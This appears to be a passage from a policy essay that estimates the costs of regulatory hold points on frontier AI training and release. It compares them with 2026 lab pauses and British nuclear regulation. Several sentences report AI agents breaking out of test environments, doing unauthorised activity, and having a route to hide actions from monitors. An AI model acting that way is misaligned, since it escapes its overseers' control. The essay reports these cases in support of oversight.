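For a single stage, let p be the days of preparation that the developer can't overlap with other useful work, and r the days of review that it can't overlap. Let q be the chance that the regulator refuses, and f the days the developer then needs to fix the problem and get a new decision. The expected delay for the model is the sum over its stages:

D = Σ (p + r + qf)

Suppose a developer needs consent for scale-up, internal use and external release, and each review takes 30 days. Suppose also that preparing for the reviews adds no delay because it overlaps completely with other work, and that the regulator never refuses consent. If no useful work can happen during a review, the three reviews delay the first release by 90 days. If two-thirds of each review overlaps with other work, each adds 10 days, for a total of 30. These totals exclude consent for expanded access,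 which would delay some users but not the first release.

A developer could often do other work during a hold, such as cleaning its training data while the regulator reviewed the scale-up, or improving its classifiers while waiting for permission to release. UA.News reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the six-week delay, and that Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Holds would therefore overlap partly with useful work, and the amount of overlap probably differs from stage to stage.

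Refusals add more to the total delay than one might expect. The table is based on the assumptions that a refusal adds 60 days, including the second review, and is equally likely at each of the three stages.

| Chance of refusal at each stage | Expected delay if reviews block all work | Expected delay if two-thirds of each review overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 days | 30 days |
| 5% | 99 days | 39 days |
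| 10% | 108 days | 48 days |
| 25% | 135 days | 75 days |
| 50% | 180 days | 120 days |

In the right-hand column, refusals add more delay than the reviews when the regulator refuses more than one application in six. The figures are averages, so a developer's actual delay may differ. With a 10 per cent chance of refusal at each stage, a developer has a 73 per cent chance of passing all three at the first attempt and being delayed only by the reviews. Otherwise it loses at least 60 more days, which is a problem if it has promised customers a date. If second applications fail as often as first ones, the expected delay from refusals is longer, rising from 45 to 60 days at a 25 per cent refusal rate.

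Nobody knows what the refusal rate would be, but events in 2026 suggest it would not be tiny. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A regulator that knew how these tests were set up might have refused some of them. Developers would respond by preparing more thoroughly, so q would fall and p would rise.

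The delay also depends on how long each review takes. With a 45-day deadline and a possible 30-day extension, three stages would take up to 135 days without extensions and up to 225 if the regulator extended every one. Overlapping two-thirds of that time would reduce the totals to 45 and 75 days.

### The delays of 2026

Developers and governments held back frontier models at least a dozen times in 2026, so there is some evidence of how much delay companies can bear.

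| What was on hold | Length | Who imposed the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | About four months, by Amodei's account | Anthropic |
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, from late April | About five weeks | The White House, informally |
| Fable 5, in June | 18 days, or 19 until customers had it back | The US Commerce Department |
| General release of GPT-5.6, from June | About two weeks | OpenAI, at the government's request |
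| Reinforcement learning on models OpenAI meant to deploy, in August | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, until 28 August | A few weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, in summer | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, from September | 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | No published end date | OpenAI |
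| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model, from November | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| General release of some Anthropic models | Until safeguards improve | Anthropic |
| Full internal use of one Anthropic model | Not published | Anthropic |

The companies imposed nine of these delays on themselves, and the government's delays did not last longer than theirs. Most of the delays with a known length lasted between 11 days and six weeks. Three hold points whose reviews overlapped well with other work would therefore delay a model about as long as the companies' voluntary delays have. Reviews that blocked all work for 90 days would last longer than any of these delays except the one for Mythos, and the developer would face them again with each new model.

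Some of the voluntary delays would probably have lasted longer if an outsider had decided when to end them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause once it had repaired the escape routes its own agents had found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. A hold point could have required them or a regulator to do so before training restarted. The pause would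 then have lasted more than 11 days, unless they could start checking while OpenAI was still making repairs.

### What a delay is worth in capability

A delay measured in days is hard to interpret without knowing how much the field advances in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by roughly 15 points a year on its Capabilities Index. At that rate, a 14-day delay is equivalent to about 0.6 points of progress (15 × 14/365).

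The table compares three delays with three leads. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table uses three months for the lead among American companies and six months, the low end of his range, for the lead over Chinese models. For open-weight models it uses four months, the gap a Townhall column gives for Meta's models.

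| Delay | Index points | Share of a 3-month lead over a US rival | Share of a 4-month lead over open-weight models | Share of a 6-month lead over Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 46% | 34% | 23% |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

These figures help explain why Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. A 90-day delay would let the closest American rival catch up and would roughly halve a six-month lead over China.

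The conversion is rough because progress comes in jumps when companies release models. Index points also don't measure whether a model has gained a dangerous ability. If AI is speeding up research, a day's delay will equal more points of progress. At twice the rate, a 90-day delay would equal 7.4 points. The delay as a share of a lead would change only if the lead grew or shrank.

### Did regulation delay British reactors?

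The history of nuclear power is an obvious reason to worry that hold points would cause long delays. Britain built 21 reactors in just under a decade during the late 1950s and 1960s, but has not completed a commercial one since Sizewell B in 1995.

The taskforce the government appointed in 2025 thought regulation was central to the decline. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton 2025), calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and names three regulatory causes of high cost and delay. The system punishes failure but can't reward success, so it encourages excessive caution. It puts process ahead of results, and it gives regulators and operators little incentive to serve the wider public interest.

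Fingleton says regulation is "not the only factor" in how projects turn out. He finds government departments slow and indecisive, and thinks companies with little competition have weak reasons to cut costs or challenge an excessive demand. He also complains that one defence project can face as many as six regulators, with none in charge. He does praise the industry's safety record.

Several of these complaints concern preparation more than the regulator's decision. Fingleton wants safety cases to become working documents for operators again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". An AI regulator that answered within 30 days could still cause delay by requiring a 1,000-page application first. Divided oversight would mainly lengthen the wait for a decision. If three governments each took 30 days to review the same model, a single stage would take 90 days with reviews in sequence, or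 30 with reviews at the same time.

Ministers have accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and aim to carry them out by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) makes ONR the single point of contact on major projects with several regulators. The government also promises a Nuclear Commission to settle disagreements between regulators, shorter safety cases, and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate". The paper's example of excessive caution is a target, derived from ONR's guidance, that limits the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. Ministers think the target leads regulators to require expensive upgrades that bring no health benefit.

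The same document describes how the loss of skilled workers between projects caused delay that had little to do with permissions. Twenty-two years passed between the first chain reaction at Sizewell B and the start of construction at Hinkley Point C. In that time most of the skilled workers retired, changed industries or went abroad, and the builders of Hinkley Point C have had to train new ones and rebuild the supply chain.

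The think tank Policy Exchange wants to go further than Fingleton. Its *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) proposes a Nuclear Regulatory Tribunal, chaired by a High Court judge, to settle disputes between ONR and builders. The tribunal would weigh costs against benefits and have a strict time limit measured in weeks. The losing side could appeal only on points of law. A similar tribunal could also shorten disputes over AI consents, but a judge would struggle to put a value on the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

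Policy Exchange also says, without giving a source, that two-thirds of the cost of a nuclear plant is interest that accrues during the project. If so, delay is exceptionally expensive for a reactor, because it earns nothing until it is finished. AI developers are in a better position because they can use their chips for other work. A $10 billion computing cluster that lasts five years would lose about $5.5 million in value each day, so leaving it idle for 90 days would waste about $490 million. Keeping two-thirds of it busy would cut the waste to about $160 million.

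Campaign groups dispute that regulation caused the delays. In a submission hosted by the campaign Stop Sizewell C, non-governmental members of the ONR-NGO Forum told the taskforce that the causes were the complexity of reactors, poor project management, a shortage of industry capacity and politicians' unrealistic promises. They also said that Sizewell C's developer caused problems in its planning application by submitting immature proposals and changing them often.

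The Forum members also cite ONR's 2024 stakeholder survey, in which 72 per cent said that ONR regulated proportionately and 9 per cent disagreed. At sites where companies were building new reactors, 75 per cent agreed and nobody disagreed. This is useful evidence against the claim that builders generally find ONR unreasonable. But the survey did not measure days lost, and people whose projects depend on ONR may hesitate to criticise it. Some of the groups also oppose the projects in question. Outsiders can't easily check Fingleton's case studies because his report, to let people speak openly, does not directly reference the evidence behind them.

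The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts some of the criticism. Its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) mentions an independent review that found a tendency towards "perfectionism and risk aversion" in ONR's culture. ONR hopes to decide on reactor designs within two years and on site licences within one, if companies submit good evidence about mature designs. Export licensing has also delayed ONR's own work. ONR needed more than two years to get a licence to share controlled information with the American nuclear regulator. Its work with the French regulator on such technology stopped for months because the French head office had changed its address and the licence needed amending.

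None of this establishes how much time reactors lost at hold points. Fingleton's summary does not list hold points among the causes of delay or separate them from design changes and construction problems. The individual cases don't settle the question either. ONR agreed to the extension for Reactor 4 at Hinkley Point B before the deadline, so the reactor did not have to stop. At Flamanville 3, the first chain reaction began within days of the regulator's agreement. EDF may have been ready and waiting, or EDF and the regulator may have timed the agreement to match the work. At Hinkley Point C, the switch to safer insulation would have required extra design work even without a hold point at the next stage.

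Measuring the delay requires knowing when the operator was ready for each stage, when it submitted its evidence and when the regulator released the hold. An AI regulator could publish all three dates for every decision from the beginning. The nuclear record is a good reason to fear long applications and divided authority, but it is weak evidence that hold points are slow.

### Competitors that do not wait

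How much a delay hurts a company depends heavily on whether its rivals are delayed too. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win its customers, investors and best researchers. Even if all the companies agree that a slowdown would be safer, none of them wants to go first. OpenAI addressed this problem in its own rules in 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

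Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down have unsettled some of the start-ups that depend on their models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company can drop them if they prove too expensive. A legal hold point would remove that option for Anthropic and its American rivals.

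American hold points would not delay China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei thinks a complete pause is undesirable partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing the theft and distillation of models.

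thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. Whether they are right depends partly on how the delays add up. If a developer can work on its next model while the regulator reviews the current one, 90 days of holds make every model 90 days late, but the gap doesn't grow. If each generation must wait until the last has passed all its reviews, the developer falls another 90 days behind each time. Two generations would then use up a six-month lead, and four would use up a year. A government worried about China should therefore care more about keeping successive models from queuing behind one another than about taking a week off each review.

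Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but a single 90-day delay would provide only a quarter of a year. Holds that slowed every generation of models would provide more of that time but would also reduce the lead further.

### A shared schedule

One way to remove the disadvantage of waiting is to make everybody wait for the same date. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal for a yearly timetable, works as follows:

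- Companies register their plans for training, saying how they expect the model to behave and what would make them stop.
- On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run.
- The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together. It assesses later ones in order of arrival.
- The regulator tests the models, partly with secret tests. Rivals get limited access and can try to show that a competitor's model is unsafe.
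- Models that pass go on sale on 31 December, and safety researchers have the next year to study them. If no model passes, the next increase in size waits.

A company that rushed to finish training in February would gain nothing over one that finished in June, so it could spend the extra months on safety without falling behind. Rivals would also have a reason to look for faults in one another's models, which would help an understaffed regulator.

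The timetable removes the relative disadvantage by lengthening the absolute delay. A model submitted on 30 June would wait 184 days, equivalent to about 7.6 index points at Epoch's rate. One submitted on 1 March would wait 305 days. The proposal allows for a shorter period if the regulator can test models faster. If deadlines were quarterly and decisions came 30 days later, a finished model would wait between one and about four months. But the regulator would need enough people to assess every company's model at once. The proposal suggests that staff could spend the rest of the cycle designing new tests.

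A 30 June deadline would also tempt a company that expected to finish on 5 July to cut corners, since missing the date could put it behind all its rivals. The regulator could reduce this temptation by accepting a slightly late model into the group if the developer had stopped to fix a safety problem.

The proposal has larger gaps. It limits the size of training runs, so it would miss improvements from better algorithms, post-training or extra computing power during use. One reader objected that a company might discover a method needing 10 to 100 times less computing power and have a strong incentive to use it, even without submitting the model. As the proposal is written, the main approval is for commercial sale, so a company could finish a model in February and use it in its own research for ten months, which would keep the most worrying part of the race going. Closing that gap would require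 a consent for internal use.

The reader who raised the objection about computing power also expected the regulator to impose an effectively unlimited pause as models approached superintelligence, because any such model would be somewhat dangerous. The proposal partly guards against this by freeing models from oversight once they are two or three generations old. Internationally, it relies on companies wanting to sell in the American market. Few would pay for an expensive training run if they couldn't sell the model in the United States, much as drug companies abandon drugs that the FDA would reject. That is plausible for a British or French developer, but the threat of losing American sales would do little to restrain a Chinese company that sells mainly at home, or a government that wants a model for its armed forces.

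### Benefits that arrive later

A hold on a safe model also delays whatever good the model would have done. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn against taking a slowdown lightly because AI could bring new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They still want the government to prepare the means to slow automated AI research in case its risks prove serious, starting with steps that would do little harm if they don't.

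A hold delays only the improvement over existing models, though. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit them. A new drug also depends on laboratory work and clinical trials, so a 90-day hold on the model that helped design it would delay the drug by at most 90 days, and by less if something else was also holding up the trials. Patients who died during the delay would never benefit from the drug.

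If a new model would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year more than its predecessor, a 90-day delay would cost about $2.5 billion. The hold would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a quarter of a percentage point, or 1 in 400. For a 30-day delay, a reduction of about 1 in 1,200 would be enough. These inputs are assumptions, and an optimist about AI might put the benefits ten times higher, in which case the hold would have to reduce the risk by ten times as much.

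A regulator can reduce the loss by allowing some uses earlier than others. While it reviewed a general release, it could let hospitals and university laboratories start using the model under supervision, as long as they did not need its dangerous abilities. Some of the most valuable benefits would then arrive almost on time, and this early use would provide evidence for the decision on general release.
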